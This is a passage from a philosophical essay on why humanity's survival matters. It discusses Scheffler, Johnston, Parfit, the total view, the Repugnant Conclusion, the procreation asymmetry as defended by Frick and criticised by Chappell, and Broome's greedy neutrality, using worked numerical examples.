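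The strength of Wolf's comparison depends on the activity. Many projects have a rough time limit. Cancer researchers want to help patients over the coming decades and centuries, so human extinction in fifty years would defeat most of that aim, but extinction in a billion years would not affect it. Someone who keeps up a folk-singing tradition probably hopes that people will sing the songs for several more generations, and knows that the songs will have changed beyond recognition long before the Sun gives out. In these cases the date matters because it determines whether there is enough time to achieve the aim, and we can accept this without saying that Alvy has more insight than we do.

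But other activities have no such time limit. Scheffler tentatively suggests that reading *The Catcher in the Rye* or eating an excellent meal might be less rewarding in a world without a human future. He thinks we may understand a good life as having a place in a chain of generations, so that even its pleasures would change if the chain were about to break. Here Wolf's doubt seems justified. People don't eat a good dinner to achieve something a century from now. If the dinner can be rewarding when they know the chain will break eventually, it is hard to see why it would be less rewarding if the chain broke sooner, except that they might be too miserable to enjoy it.

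### Johnston's regress

Johnston has a more formal objection. He once heard a mother at a dinner party say that nobody can flourish without having children who flourish. He understood the impulse, but noticed that if humanity is going to end, her claim implies that no one has ever flourished. The last people will have no children, so they won't flourish. Their parents then won't have children who flourish, so they won't flourish either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier generation.

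He thinks Scheffler's argument leads to the same place. Scheffler calls a life "value-laden" if it is full of activities and relationships that the person values. Johnston's regress goes like this:

1. People can live value-laden lives only if some of those who come after them live value-laden lives.
2. Humanity will end, so there will be a last generation.
3. Nobody comes after the last generation, so its members don't live value-laden lives.
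4. The only people who come after the second-to-last generation are the members of the last one. Since they don't live value-laden lives, the second-to-last generation doesn't either.
5. The same reasoning applies to the generation before that, and so on back to the first human beings.

It follows that nobody has ever lived a value-laden life, and that Alvy was right about his homework. Johnston compares this to a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays each round of investors with money from the next, so it always needs a next round. If value worked like this, there could be value only if humanity never ended. Since that's absurd, he concludes that the first step must be false.

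The steps after the first are hard to fault, but Scheffler may not be committed to the first. He says that humanity needs to have a future, which isn't quite the same as saying that it needs a future full of value. If successors only have to *exist*, the regress stops almost at once, because only the last generation has no successors and suffers the loss. If people needed five further generations, only the last five would suffer it.

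Johnston doubts that anyone can be content with this weaker claim. He asks us to imagine that humanity survives, but only as Mafia-like families fighting one another across the galaxy, or as docile humans whom aliens keep as food. He finds these prospects at least as demoralising as extinction. If being demoralised is our evidence that we need humanity to have a future, it seems to be equally good evidence that we need that future to be decent.

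That may be so, but a decent future needn't be one in which people have worthwhile successors of their own. An Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies commentary on Scheffler's book suggests that future people must share at least some of our values and must not live in abject misery. The last generation could satisfy both conditions. The regress works only if having no successors is enough to stop a generation from giving the previous one what it needs. It clearly isn't enough in the case of cancer research. If researchers in the second-to-last generation find a cure, it will save members of the last generation from pain and early death, which is worth doing whether or not those patients have anyone to leave their own work to.

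Altshuler finds a related idea in the French philosopher Simone de Beauvoir. On his reading, she thinks that whatever we make is a "point of departure" that other people are free to build on or ignore, and that our projects have meaning because others *could* take them up. An engineer who builds a bridge hopes that people will use it. Those people must be free and well enough off to do so, but their journeys don't have to benefit a further generation. Even on Beauvoir's view, though, the last engineers would have nobody to build for once everyone else had gone.

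The other way to avoid the regress is to say that the dependence is only partial. Suppose that each generation's lives contain 60 units of value that don't depend on the future, from things like friendship, pleasure and the relief of pain, and that each generation also gains an amount equal to 40% of the value of the next generation's lives. The last generation then has 60. The one before it has 60 plus 40% of 60, which is 84. Going further back, the totals are about 94, 97 and 99, approaching 100. In general, if *a* is the value that doesn't depend on the future and *b* is the share that each generation gains from the next (less than 1), the total approaches *a*/(1 − *b*). Every generation ends up with nothing only if *a* is zero, which is the case Johnston describes.

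The figures are arbitrary, but they show that a loss can pass back through the generations and still fade. They also suggest an answer to Alvy. Under the same rule, people would lose a good deal if humanity ended in fifty years and practically nothing if it ended in a billion, so we don't have to suppose that anyone is confused about large numbers.

Partial dependence fits the exceptions that Scheffler allows, since relief from pain and friendship are the sort of thing that would make up the 60, but it doesn't fit his remark about the very idea that things matter. Johnston thinks ordinary joy refutes that remark. People rightly take joy in eating, conversation, music, raising children and seeing their friends, and this joy is justified without confirmation from later generations. He thinks even the last people might be thankful for all the good things that human lives have contained. This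 is persuasive against the view that nothing would matter without a future, but it doesn't show that medical research or political reform would be as worthwhile as before.

If the dependence is partial and fades in this way, Scheffler's argument gives people now alive a good reason to want humanity to survive them by a few centuries, but hardly any reason to care whether it lasts for ten thousand years or a billion. Johnston similarly says that people concerned only with keeping their own lives worthwhile could accept horrible global warming so long as it came after the next few generations. Later generations will have their own reasons for wanting the end to come later still, which James Lenman calls "generation-centred" reasons, but showing that the distant future matters a great deal *now* requires a different argument.

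### Would people who lost heart be making a mistake?

Harry Frankfurt thinks that many activities would keep their value without a human future because we value them for their own sake. As Altshuler quotes him, a marvellous painting, string quartet or novel may be enormously satisfying to produce even if nobody will be around to admire it for long. On this view, an artist who gave up would overlook a good reason to carry on.

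Altshuler replies that valuing something is different from valuing the work of producing it. He imagines Frankfurt alone on an island with a quill and a scroll, knowing that the island will sink into the sea soon after his death, before anyone finds it. Altshuler asks whether Frankfurt would still write his reply to Scheffler. Frankfurt might still think philosophy is valuable, but writing it is hard work, and Altshuler suspects that most people could not face it without the prospect of readers. He concludes that not writing in that situation need not be a mistake, because an achievement is in a sense incomplete without an audience.

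This is surely partly true, at least of writing replies to other philosophers. But people in the infertile world, unlike someone alone on an island, would have readers for decades. Altshuler answers that the approval has to continue, since otherwise we couldn't tell good work from work that merely suits a passing fashion, but fifty years seems long enough for most fashions to pass.

In an example of Timmerman's, an artist called Alice is carving an ice sculpture for a one-night exhibition. The sculpture will melt by dawn, nobody may photograph it and the guests won't discuss it with anyone else. Halfway through, she learns that humanity has become infertile. The same people will still see the sculpture and appreciate it just as much as she had expected. Timmerman thinks it would be misguided of her to regard it as less worthwhile because the tradition of sculpting will die out, although he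 accepts that reasonable people may disagree. If he is right, a present activity loses value when the end of humanity takes away something it was supposed to achieve, not merely because it no longer belongs to a continuing history.

Timmerman also thinks that people could often make up for what they had lost. A cancer researcher whose work had become pointless could turn to fighting global poverty, and her life might be as valuable as she had expected. But a few years into the infertility there would be no small children left to save, and Timmerman says that such projects would become scarcer as the population fell. Still, his point is a reasonable objection to anyone who assumes that people would have nothing worthwhile to turn to.

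In an unpublished paper, R. Jay Wallace instead diagnoses the reaction as a kind of trauma. People who have suffered a terrible loss often can't work or enjoy their food, and we don't conclude that the work has become pointless or the food worse. If the last generation lost heart in this way, their reaction to the loss of humanity would be understandable, but they would be wrong to infer that nothing else was worth doing. This fits well with the suggestion in Metz (2016), *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race*, that our reason to care about humanity's future comes from our attachment to it and not from what we contribute to it. Someone can be attached to a friend without thinking that her own work is worthless unless he survives.

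It may therefore be reasonable to lament the end of humanity but a mistake to give up on one's own activities because of it. Timmerman argues that we could have reason to lament humanity's end even if it made nobody's life worse overall, because the world would contain far less good than we had reason to expect. He compares it to expecting intelligent beings to evolve on a distant planet and flourish for hundreds of millions of years, then learning that a black hole will destroy the planet just before they evolve.

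Cholbi (2015) develops this thought in *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality* by describing people who think only experiences have value and want the world to contain as much value as possible. They don't care whether later generations carry on their traditions or remember them. They see time only as a medium in which good things can happen, and they consider no moment more important than any other. Cholbi argues that they would have at least as strong a reason as Scheffler to hope that humanity survives, if its future would be good on the whole, because a longer future leaves more time for people to have good experiences. They could go on gardening or playing the violin in an infertile world without thinking these activities any less worthwhile, and still regard the infertility as a disaster.

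## The view that value lies in each life worth living

The people Cholbi describes hold something close to the total view, on which a world is better the greater the sum of welfare in it. If the people who ever live have lifetime welfare *w*<sub>1</sub>, *w*<sub>2</sub>, …, *w*<sub>n</sub>, the value of the world is *w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>n</sub>. A life with positive welfare raises this sum by the same amount whether it begins tomorrow or in a million years. On this view, humanity's survival matters because of the people who would live if it survived, and it would matter just as much if none of them ever thought about us.

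### Parfit's three outcomes

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, compares three outcomes:

1. Peace.
2. A nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population.
3. A nuclear war that kills everyone.

The second outcome is worse than the first, and the third is worse than the second. Parfit thinks most people would say the greater difference is between peace and the war that kills 99%. That seems natural if we count deaths. With a population of 8 billion, the war that kills 99% kills 7.92 billion people, and the war that kills everyone kills only 80 million more.

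Parfit thinks the difference between the two wars is "very much greater". The 80 million survivors of the first war could rebuild, and their descendants might continue for the billion years he expects the Earth to remain habitable. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If its whole possible history were a day, its history so far would be a fraction of a second, and the war that left no survivors would prevent the rest.

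Parfit says that two very different groups would agree with his ranking. One is utilitarians like Henry Sidgwick, who thought that destroying mankind would be the greatest of all conceivable crimes because it would so reduce the possible sum of happiness. The other group cares little about the sum of happiness and a great deal about science, art and progress towards a just world, and would agree because the highest achievements of these kinds probably lie ahead. So someone can accept the ranking without holding the total view.

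The ranking depends on the assumption that the survivors would recover. In *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost-effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden accept the total view but question this assumption. Suppose that after the first war the population stayed at 1% of what it would otherwise have been, for as long as humanity lasted. If people were equally well off in either case, that war would destroy 99% of the future's value, and killing the survivors would destroy only the last 1%. Extinction would be just as bad as Parfit thought, but the first war would be nearly as bad.

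How much is at stake also depends on how many people there could be. The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated in 2013 that if our descendants settle the stars, they could number at least 10<sup>32</sup>, each living for a century. Tarsney and Thomas (2020) report in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* that his figure rises to 10<sup>52</sup> if we include computer simulations whose lives would feel like ours. Newberry reports in *How many lives does the future hold?* that Bostrom gave figures of 10<sup>35</sup> and 10<sup>58</sup> in 2014. All these figures are estimates of how many lives physics would permit, not forecasts of how many there will be.

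With numbers like these, tiny changes in probability seem to matter enormously. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the smallest figure is right and that extinction now would prevent all those lives. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in a billion billion would then save a trillion future lives on average, more than a hundred times as many as there are people alive today. Bostrom argues in this way himself. (Whether anyone could know that they had lowered a risk by so little is another matter.)

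### What an eventual end takes away

These figures are all finite, and the argument does not require infinite ones. Suppose that 10 billion people live in each century and that each has a lifetime welfare of 1. We can compare a humanity that lasts 10 more centuries with one that lasts 1,000, first assuming that we are alone and then assuming that there are distant beings whose welfare totals a fixed amount *D*.

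| | 10 centuries | 1,000 centuries | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity alone | 10<sup>11</sup> | 10<sup>13</sup> | 9.9 × 10<sup>12</sup> |
| Humanity and distant beings | 10<sup>11</sup> + *D* | 10<sup>13</sup> + *D* | 9.9 × 10<sup>12</sup> |

Humanity ends in both columns. The end limits the total value but doesn't reduce the value of lives already lived, and a later end is better because it leaves room for more lives. This doesn't refute Craig, because the total view assumes that a life can be good without lasting forever. But his arguments didn't refute that assumption, and if we accept it, impermanence gives us no reason to care less about how long humanity lasts.

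The distant beings also make no difference, whatever the size of *D*, because they belong to the background population, the beings who exist whichever option we choose. Tarsney and Thomas call a theory *separable* if it always lets us ignore the background, so that *X* together with a background *Z* is better than *Y* together with *Z* exactly when *X* is better than *Y*. The total view is separable because it simply adds up everyone's welfare.

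On the total view, the importance of humanity's survival depends on how much value it adds, not on its share of all value. A doctor who saves a patient does as much good in a country of a billion people as in a country of a million. If *D* were 10<sup>30</sup>, humanity's share would be tiny, which may be why people feel that other civilisations would make us less important. We can ignore the distant beings only if *D* is finite, and we couldn't ignore a replacement for humanity in the same way.

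### Whether the future would be good on balance

The example assumes that people's lives are worth living. If the average value of a life were −1 instead of 1, the longer history would be worse by 9.9 × 10<sup>12</sup>, and the huge numbers that seemed to make survival important would be a reason for an early end.

In surveys that Mogensen cites, about 84% of people worldwide call themselves very or quite happy, including about 32% who say they are very happy. They may be exaggerating, and people living now may be a poor guide to anyone living in a hundred thousand years. Parfit (2011), in *On what matters*, was inclined to believe that there had been more happiness than suffering even in the parts of the past he knew about.

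In his last paper, Parfit imagines that we discover a way to live for a thousand years that would leave us unable to have children. Everyone chooses this, and human history ends when they die. Pessimists would say that this isn't bad, because it spares later generations the suffering that most lives contain. Parfit thought this bleak view had been fairly plausible in earlier centuries, but that our successors would be able to prevent most human suffering. It seems reasonable to believe that they would be able to, but it is harder to say whether they would do it.

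Roger Crisp has a more radical reason for pessimism. In *Pessimism about the Future* he imagines an asteroid that is about to destroy all sentient life on Earth permanently. He argues that it is at least as reasonable to think this would be good overall as to think it would be bad, though he doesn't claim that it would be good. His reason is that some suffering, such as an hour of torture by electric shock, may be so bad that no amount of happiness could make up for it, and there will be many more such hours if the asteroid misses. This argument doesn't rely on a prediction that suffering will exceed happiness.

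One difficulty is that happiness can clearly make up for an hour of pain from a hangnail. Suppose a series of hours begins with the hangnail and ends with the torture, each slightly worse than the one before. Somewhere in the series, a slight increase in pain must take us from an hour that some amount of happiness could outweigh to one that no amount could. Crisp compares this to baldness. We know that a man with no hair is bald and that a man with a full head of hair isn't, even if we can't say which hair makes the difference. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a real distinction must have a sharp boundary, but I doubt it resolves the difficulty.

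One hair hardly changes how bald a man is, but a volt or two here would make an infinite difference to how much happiness it takes to outweigh the pain.

Crisp makes a stronger point when he says that most people who feel sure that happiness can outweigh torture have never been tortured. Even those who have suffered terribly may not be able to recall the suffering. He quotes the Victorian writer Harriet Martineau, who said of the pains of her illness that "even memory can lay no hold upon them". Anyone he persuades has to give up the total view in its ordinary form, because in a sum of ordinary numbers enough small gains always outweigh a loss. But the asteroid he imagines kills every sentient creature. If only humans died out, torture would end, while wild animals would still starve and be eaten alive.

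Our treatment of animals is a further reason for doubt. The philosopher Todd May thinks we should take seriously the idea that human extinction would be desirable, because we cause so much animal suffering and will probably continue to. In 2007, farms in the United States alone produced nearly 9 billion broiler chickens. At that rate there would be nearly 900 billion in a century, compared with the 10 billion people in the example. If each chicken's life had a welfare of only about −0.011, on a scale where each person's is 1, the chickens' total welfare would cancel out the people's.

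Nobody knows the right figure, or even whether it is negative. Mogensen cites Norwood and Lusk, who deny that broiler farms cause suffering on a large scale, because the birds have plenty of food and few die before slaughter. Wild animals add to the uncertainty. The populations of land vertebrates have shrunk by an average of 28% in about forty years, which counts in humanity's favour if most of those animals' lives are worse than nothing, but against us if their lives are good. In the very long run, our descendants may also be the only ones able to protect other species from the brightening Sun.

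It would be equally rash to assume that farming will stay as it is today for a billion years or that people will treat other creatures better merely because they could. Mogensen adds that our record with animals may be a bad sign for any artificial minds we create and regard as tools. Whether the total view supports humanity's survival therefore depends on an uncertain forecast of how people will treat other beings.

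Parfit ended his last book, the third volume of *On What Matters* (2017), with the hope that some of our successors might live lives that would give everyone, including those who suffered most, "reasons to be glad that the Universe exists". He didn't think that this would justify past suffering. On the total view, it can be better for humanity to go on even if the future doesn't justify that suffering, because the past is part of the background population. If history so far had a value of −100 and the future would add 40, history as a whole would still not have been worth it, but it would be better for humanity to go on.

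Parfit also thought that humanity's survival matters even more if we are the only rational beings in the universe. In the second volume he explains that it may then depend on us and our successors whether the existence of the universe will have been good on the whole. This doesn't follow from the total view, on which raising the total from −20 to 20 is as good as raising it from 100 to 140. Someone who agrees with Parfit must think either that getting the total above zero is especially important, or that other rational beings might eventually fill the places we left empty.

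### The Repugnant Conclusion

The best-known objection to the total view is that it lets quantity make up for quality. However wonderful the lives of ten billion people are, the total view implies that some much larger population would be better, even if everyone in it had a life barely worth living. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. Mogensen quotes him as saying that the people in the larger population never suffer, but "all they have is muzak and potatoes".

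One reply is that the conclusion is hard to avoid even if we don't begin with the total view. Parfit gives an argument that we can follow with some made-up figures:

1. In world A, 10 billion people each have a welfare of 100.
2. World A+ contains the same people and another 10 billion at 50, living somewhere the first group will never hear of. The extra lives are well worth living and harm nobody, so some people would say that A+ is better than A.
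3. In world B, all 20 billion people are at 80. The worse-off half has gained 30 each and the better-off half has lost only 20 each, so B seems better than A+.
4. B is therefore better than A. By repeating the steps, we eventually reach a world Z, in which an enormous number of people have lives barely worth living.

Calling the extra lives worthless isn't enough to resist the second step, because even if A+ is neither better nor worse than A, it still seems to follow that B is not worse than A. Many people already find that hard to believe. To resist the third step, we would have to say that how well the best-off people live matters most. Parfit disliked both options, but he didn't think the argument forced him to accept the Repugnant Conclusion.

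Critical-level theories avoid the Repugnant Conclusion by subtracting a fixed amount *c* from each person's welfare before adding up, so a new life makes the world better only if its welfare is above *c*. Adding lives barely worth living then makes the world worse, however many are added. But these theories have a repugnant consequence of their own, which is that it can be better to create one person with a wretched life than several people whose lives are worth living. If *c* is 2, adding one person at −10 changes the total by −12, while adding thirteen people at 1 changes it by −13.

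A critical level also changes the case for survival. In the earlier example, the extra 990 centuries add 9.9 × 10<sup>12</sup> × (1 − *c*). If *c* is 0.5, they are worth half as much as before, and if *c* is 2, they make the world worse by 9.9 × 10<sup>12</sup>. John Broome, who defends a theory of this kind, doesn't claim to know where the level lies. According to a note in *On the survival of humanity*, he is sure the absence of so many future lives would matter a great deal and is inclined to think it would be bad, but he says philosophers have more work to do before they can be certain.

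Another option is to keep adding up welfare across lives but deny that welfare is a single quantity. Perhaps each life contains some amount of higher goods, such as understanding and artistic creativity, and some amount of lower ones, such as the taste of potatoes. If any gain in the higher goods takes priority over any gain in the lower ones, no number of lives with only muzak and potatoes could be better than ten billion wonderful lives. Mogensen notes that this could also answer the argument about chickens. If the best human lives contain higher goods and broilers' lives are bad only with respect to lower ones, no number of broilers' lives could outweigh them. This result is suspiciously convenient for humans, who eat the chickens. In any case, the priority seems too strong, because it implies that the slightest gain in artistic understanding is worth more than relieving any number of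 ordinary aches.

People who can't accept the Repugnant Conclusion can still believe that humanity's survival matters because of the lives it would contain. They only need to think that a long future of *very* good lives would make the world better, and critical-level theories allow this. But they can't infer that a life would make the world better just because it would be worth living.

### People as containers for welfare

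Frick objects to that step even when the lives are very good. In *On the survival of humanity* he describes what he calls the Argument from Additional Lives: if humanity lasts longer, there will be more happy lives, and more happy lives make the world better, so we have reason to make humanity last. He complains that this treats people as containers for welfare, as if they mattered because of the happiness they have. He thinks instead that we care about people's welfare because we care about people. So if someone exists, it matters that her life goes well, but this gives us no reason to create her so that there will be more welfare.

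Frick's view doesn't make us indifferent to which people will exist. Suppose we can create either someone whose welfare would be 3 or a different person whose welfare would be 5. He says the second outcome is better, since it does better by the people who exist in it. Nor does he claim that adding a good life is never an improvement. To undermine the argument, he thinks it is enough that adding worthwhile lives is neutral in many situations and over a wide range of welfare. (Misery is different, according to the asymmetry, which he also defends.)

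Parfit's thousand-year lives are a good test of the complaint about containers. Suppose one generation of ten billion people lives for ten centuries, and each person has a welfare of 10. Their total welfare is 10<sup>11</sup>, the same as for ten generations of the same size whose members each live for a century with a welfare of 1. The total view implies that the two histories are equally good. Someone might prefer the first because people live longer, or the second because more people live at all, but neither reason counts on the total view.

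The complaint is older than Frick's article. Peter Singer once described the utilitarian view as treating sentient beings as "receptacles of something valuable", so that it doesn't matter if one breaks as long as its contents can be poured into another. *The Separateness of Persons Objection* illustrates the problem with Connie, who has enough anti-venom to save only one of two people. Since the total value will be the same whichever she saves, she feels as indifferent as if she were choosing between a twenty-dollar bill and two tens, which is clearly the wrong way to feel about the choice.

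Chappell, in *Value Receptacles*, replies that a utilitarian needn't be like Connie. His version, which he calls token-pluralistic utilitarianism, treats each person's welfare as separately valuable for its own sake. On this view, Connie should want to save each of the two people, and should feel torn because she can't save both. Their claims on her are equally strong, but satisfying one doesn't satisfy the other. She would act as before but would no longer treat people like banknotes.

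This seems to answer Singer's version of the charge, but it is less clear that it answers Frick's. Connie's patients already exist, so she can want to save them for their own sakes. If humanity dies out, there is nobody for whose sake we should have created the next generation. A defender of the total view can reply that each of those lives would still have been a distinct good, and that we can regret the absence of each one without thinking of the people as containers. Frick can accept that we would be glad of such lives once people were living them, and still deny that their absence is a loss.

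## The asymmetry between creating happy lives and creating miserable ones

Most people who deny that a missing happy life is a loss accept an asymmetry. They think we have a reason not to create a life if it would be miserable, but no reason to create one just because it would be happy. If a couple know that any child of theirs would live in constant agony, they have a strong reason not to have one. But if they know that the child would be happy, hardly anyone thinks they do wrong by staying childless. The asymmetry matters a great deal to the value of humanity's survival because, on the total view, nearly all the value of a long future comes from happy people who don't exist yet.

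Narveson (1967), in *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, was the first to discuss the asymmetry. He wanted to defend utilitarians against the charge that they must tell everyone to have as many happy children as possible. He imagines a country called Fervia, whose king announces that the Fervians' happiness is about to rise because a city of blissful Martians will soon join the country and bring up the average. The Fervians have no reason to celebrate, because none of them will be happier than before. Narveson thinks we make the king's mistake if we say that having a happy child increases people's happiness. Nobody's happiness has increased, because the child didn't exist before and so can't be happier than it was.

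Narveson treats misery differently from happiness because he thinks breaking a duty requires someone who is failed or harmed. A couple with a miserable child have inflicted misery on someone, but a childless couple haven't failed to make their child happy, since they have no child. In a later paper, he wrote that we are "in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people".

Many ordinary reactions fit this. Benatar, in *Every Conceivable Harm*, points out that we are rightly sad about people who suffer far away, but are not sad about the happy people who might have lived on uninhabited islands and planets. Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, finds the same attitude in public policy. When economists estimate the value of safer roads, they count the people the roads will save but ignore those people's descendants, whose total welfare will generally be much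 greater. Broome argues that a shortage of resources can't explain this, because people already alive use resources too and we don't hope to be rid of them. Our reaction to empty planets seems weaker evidence than the economists' estimates, since we may fail to feel sad about absent people merely because we have nobody in particular to picture.

Draper (2023), in *Benatar and Beyond*, gives a good reason to doubt that the asymmetry can be explained by the idea that harming people is worse than failing to benefit them. We could give an existing person several more decades of happiness, or create someone who would enjoy the same number of happy decades. Both are benefits, but the reason to help the existing person seems much stronger.

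McMahan (1981), in *Problems of Population Theory*, named the asymmetry and showed that Narveson's explanation of it does not quite work. If coming into existence cannot make anyone better off, it cannot make anyone worse off either, so Narveson cannot count a child's miserable life as a reason against creating the child. McMahan suggests that Narveson needs a "complainant". On this view, an act is wrong only if it is worse for somebody who exists or will exist, and coming into existence can be bad for a person. The miserable child then has a complaint about being created, while a happy child who never exists has no complaint about not being created.

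But the need for a complainant causes problems when our choice determines who will exist. McMahan imagines a woman with a temporary condition that would cause a disability in any child she conceives now. If she waits, she will have a different child, without the disability. Nearly everyone thinks she should wait. But if she doesn't, her child will have a life worth living and could not have had a better one, so nobody can complain. Parfit called this the non-identity problem. It affects whole generations, because any major policy changes when people conceive and therefore which people exist. A policy that slowly ruined the Earth might leave everyone in the distant future with a poor life, yet none of them could complain, since without the policy they would not have existed.

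### Frick's comparison with promises

Frick (2014), in *'Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People'*, tries to explain the asymmetry in a way that also gives the woman a reason to wait. If you know that you couldn't keep a promise to walk your neighbour's dog, you have a reason not to make it. But you have no reason to make a promise just because you could keep it. The reason to keep a promise is conditional on having made it. Frick finds the same pattern outside morality. A climber who lacks an oxygen mask has a reason not to attempt Everest, but owning a mask is no reason to go.

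He thinks our reasons to benefit people are conditional on their existing. His basic principle is that we have a moral reason to (if we create a new person, make that person's life at least worth living). The reason applies to the whole conditional in brackets, so we can comply either by creating someone whose life is worth living or by creating nobody.

- If a child's life would unavoidably be miserable, creating nobody is the only way to comply, so we have a reason not to create the child.
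- If a child's life would be happy, we comply whether or not we create the child, so we have no reason to do so.

Without the brackets, the reason would arise only once we had created the child, too late to count against creating a miserable one.

Frick adds a principle for choices between possible people. If we are going to create one of two people, we should create the one for whom we can better satisfy the standard that will then apply. This gives the woman a reason to wait. For humanity as a whole, Frick's view implies that we should make sure future generations live well *if* there are any, but that their happiness is no reason to make sure there are some. (He thinks we may have a different reason, which he discusses in *On the survival of humanity*: the final value of humanity itself.)

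As Frick recognises, it would be circular to rest the whole case on these principles. A standard that we can fail, but gain nothing by meeting, is already lopsided. He therefore gives a separate argument that nobody need regret a missing happy life:

1. People's welfare matters because people matter.
2. A person matters because of properties she has, such as being able to have reasons and choose ends.
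3. Someone who never exists has no properties.
4. So if someone never exists, the fact that she isn't happy is of no moral concern.

Frick, adapting a remark by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, says that we have reason to deplore it when a person lacks happiness, but not when someone who would have been happy never exists.

### Where Chappell's criticisms succeed

In *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, Bykvist and Campbell (2025) consider Frick's account more plausible than earlier ones. Chappell also admires it, but he thinks the separate argument fails. If we replace happiness with misery, the same steps imply that when someone never exists, the fact that she isn't miserable doesn't matter morally. Frick doesn't want to conclude that we have no reason to avoid creating miserable people, so he explains that we can have a reason against an outcome because of a person who would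 exist in it, even if she never exists. Chappell agrees, and asks why we can't also have a reason *for* an outcome because of a person who would exist in it and flourish. Frick considers only reasons to regret an outcome. If we don't create the happy person, there is nobody for whose sake we can regret it, but we may still have had a reason to create her.

Benatar accepts the asymmetry but makes a similar objection to the philosopher Rivka Weinberg's explanation of it. Weinberg says we have no duty to create happy people because failing to create them sets back nobody's interests. Benatar agrees that it doesn't, but replies that creating a happy person advances somebody's interests, while refraining from creating a miserable person advances nobody's. Weinberg's explanation works only if we consider what happens when people break each supposed duty and ignore what happens when they fulfil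 it.

This criticism seems right. It undermines the argument that was supposed to support the asymmetry without assuming it, though it doesn't show that the asymmetry is false. Aaron (2022) likewise denies that Frick's conclusion follows from the idea that we should benefit people for their own sakes, and rejects comparisons like the one with promises.

Chappell has a more general objection to that comparison. Breaking a promise is bad and keeping one is neutral, so as far as promises are concerned, a world without any could not be improved. If people's lives were like promises, a world of even the happiest people would be no better than a barren rock. Chappell finds this nihilistic and disrespectful to people. That seems a little unfair to Frick, who thinks it matters very much how people fare once they exist. But his view does give us no welfare-based reason to prefer a flourishing Earth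 to an empty one. Someone who already accepts that may find the comparison helpful, but others can reply that a promise is useful for what it does for people, whereas a good life seems worth having for its own sake.

Chappell also doubts that Frick can solve the non-identity problem. Suppose one possible child would reach a welfare of 40, the most possible for them, while another would reach 90 out of a possible 100. If we satisfy the standard better by giving a child more of what is possible *for that child*, we should create the one at 40, which is surely wrong. Frick could instead measure both children on the same scale, which would favor the child at 90. But if neither child's absence would be a loss, it is hard to see why we should compare them this way. This objection damages Frick's view less than the others do, since he could restrict his principle to people with similar potential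 and still cover many ordinary choices.

### Broome's greedy neutrality

Frick's principles are mainly about reasons, but whether humanity's survival would make the world better is a question about value. Applied to value, the asymmetry implies that adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse. Broome calls this the intuition of neutrality. He finds it very attractive but thinks it is mistaken.

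Broome first shows that "neutral" can't mean "equally good". If it did, adding a person with a welfare of 5 would be as good as adding nobody, and so would adding her with a welfare of 6. Her having 6 would then be no better than her having 5, which is absurd, since 6 is better for her and worse for no one. Defenders of neutrality therefore have to say that the outcomes with and without her are *incommensurate*, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. Broome's example of a choice between incommensurate options is that of Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to decide between looking after his mother in occupied France and leaving to join the Free French forces.

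This sounds reasonable, but it has a surprising consequence. Mogensen (2021), in *Do not go gentle*, illustrates it with figures like these, in which Ann exists whatever happens and Beth may never exist:

| Outcome | Ann's welfare | Beth's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | Never exists |
| Q | 5 | 1 |
| R | 4 | 4 |

Q differs from P only by adding someone whose life is worth living, so by neutrality Q is not worse than P. R is better than Q, because the total is higher and the two women share it equally. It follows that R is not worse than P. (If it were, Q would be worse than P too, since Q is worse than R.) But the only differences between R and P are that Ann loses 1, which is bad, and that Beth exists, which is supposed to be neutral. The neutral change has cancelled out the bad one. Broome calls this sort of neutrality *greedy*, because it can "swallow up bad things and neutralize them",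 and it can do the same to good things.

We can apply this to extinction by adding an outcome S, in which Ann has 4 and Beth never exists. If Beth stands for future generations, S is a disaster that harms the people now alive and also ends humanity. By neutrality, S is not worse than R, which differs only by including Beth. Since R is better than Q, S can't be worse than Q either. So the disaster is not worse than a history in which the people now alive keep everything they have and their successors have lives worth living. Most people who are drawn to the asymmetry would find this very hard to accept. They may think that future happy people add nothing to the world's value, but they don't think this makes harming people already alive any less bad.

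Broome's example is global warming, which he expects to kill tens of millions of people. It will also change how many people ever live, probably by a larger number, because each person may have a line of descendants. If these changes are greedily neutral, they will probably cancel out the badness of the deaths, and global warming will not be bad. Broome finds this absurd, so he gives up the intuition. He concludes that there can be at most one neutral level of welfare, as critical-level theories hold.

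He allows that the intuition may survive as a claim about responsibility. A couple might make the world better by having a child and still do nothing wrong by not having one. Similarly, someone could accept that extinction would make the world worse by preventing good lives, but deny that this gives anyone a duty to prevent it. (Contractualists, who ask what people owe to one another, may find this congenial.)

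Other philosophers, including Frick, reject the principle that a bad thing and a neutral thing must add up to a bad thing, which Frick calls the Decomposition Principle. In his dissertation, he also suggests a way to resist Broome's reasoning. He thinks how two outcomes compare can depend on what else people could have chosen. If P and Q are the only options, Beth's low welfare is no objection to Q, because the only way to avoid it is for her not to exist. If R is available too, choosing Q is unfair to her, and this can make Q worse than P. Then we can no longer use Q to show that R is not worse than P. The drawback is that we can't rank two histories of humanity until we know which others were possible.

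### Whether the asymmetry favours extinction

Nils Holtug argued in 2004 that the asymmetry implies that humanity should die out. He supposes that everyone now alive would be equally happy with or without children. Among the billions of people to come, a few would surely be miserable. Their misery counts against creating them, and the happiness of the rest doesn't count in favour, so extinction would be better. On this reasoning, even one miserable life among ten billion wonderful ones would make extinction better.

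Mogensen replies that Holtug misunderstands the kind of neutrality involved. Holtug treats happy lives like zeros in a sum, where any number of zeros plus a negative number gives a negative number. But as Broome showed, neutral lives can't be zeros, because a life at 5 and a life at 6 would then add the same amount. They are incommensurate with no life at all, so they can swallow up bad things, including miserable lives. Mogensen's figures need a third person, whom we can call Cara:

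| Outcome | Ann's welfare | Beth's welfare | Cara's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 5 | Never exists | Never exists |
| Dull future | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Mixed future | 5 | −1 | 5 |

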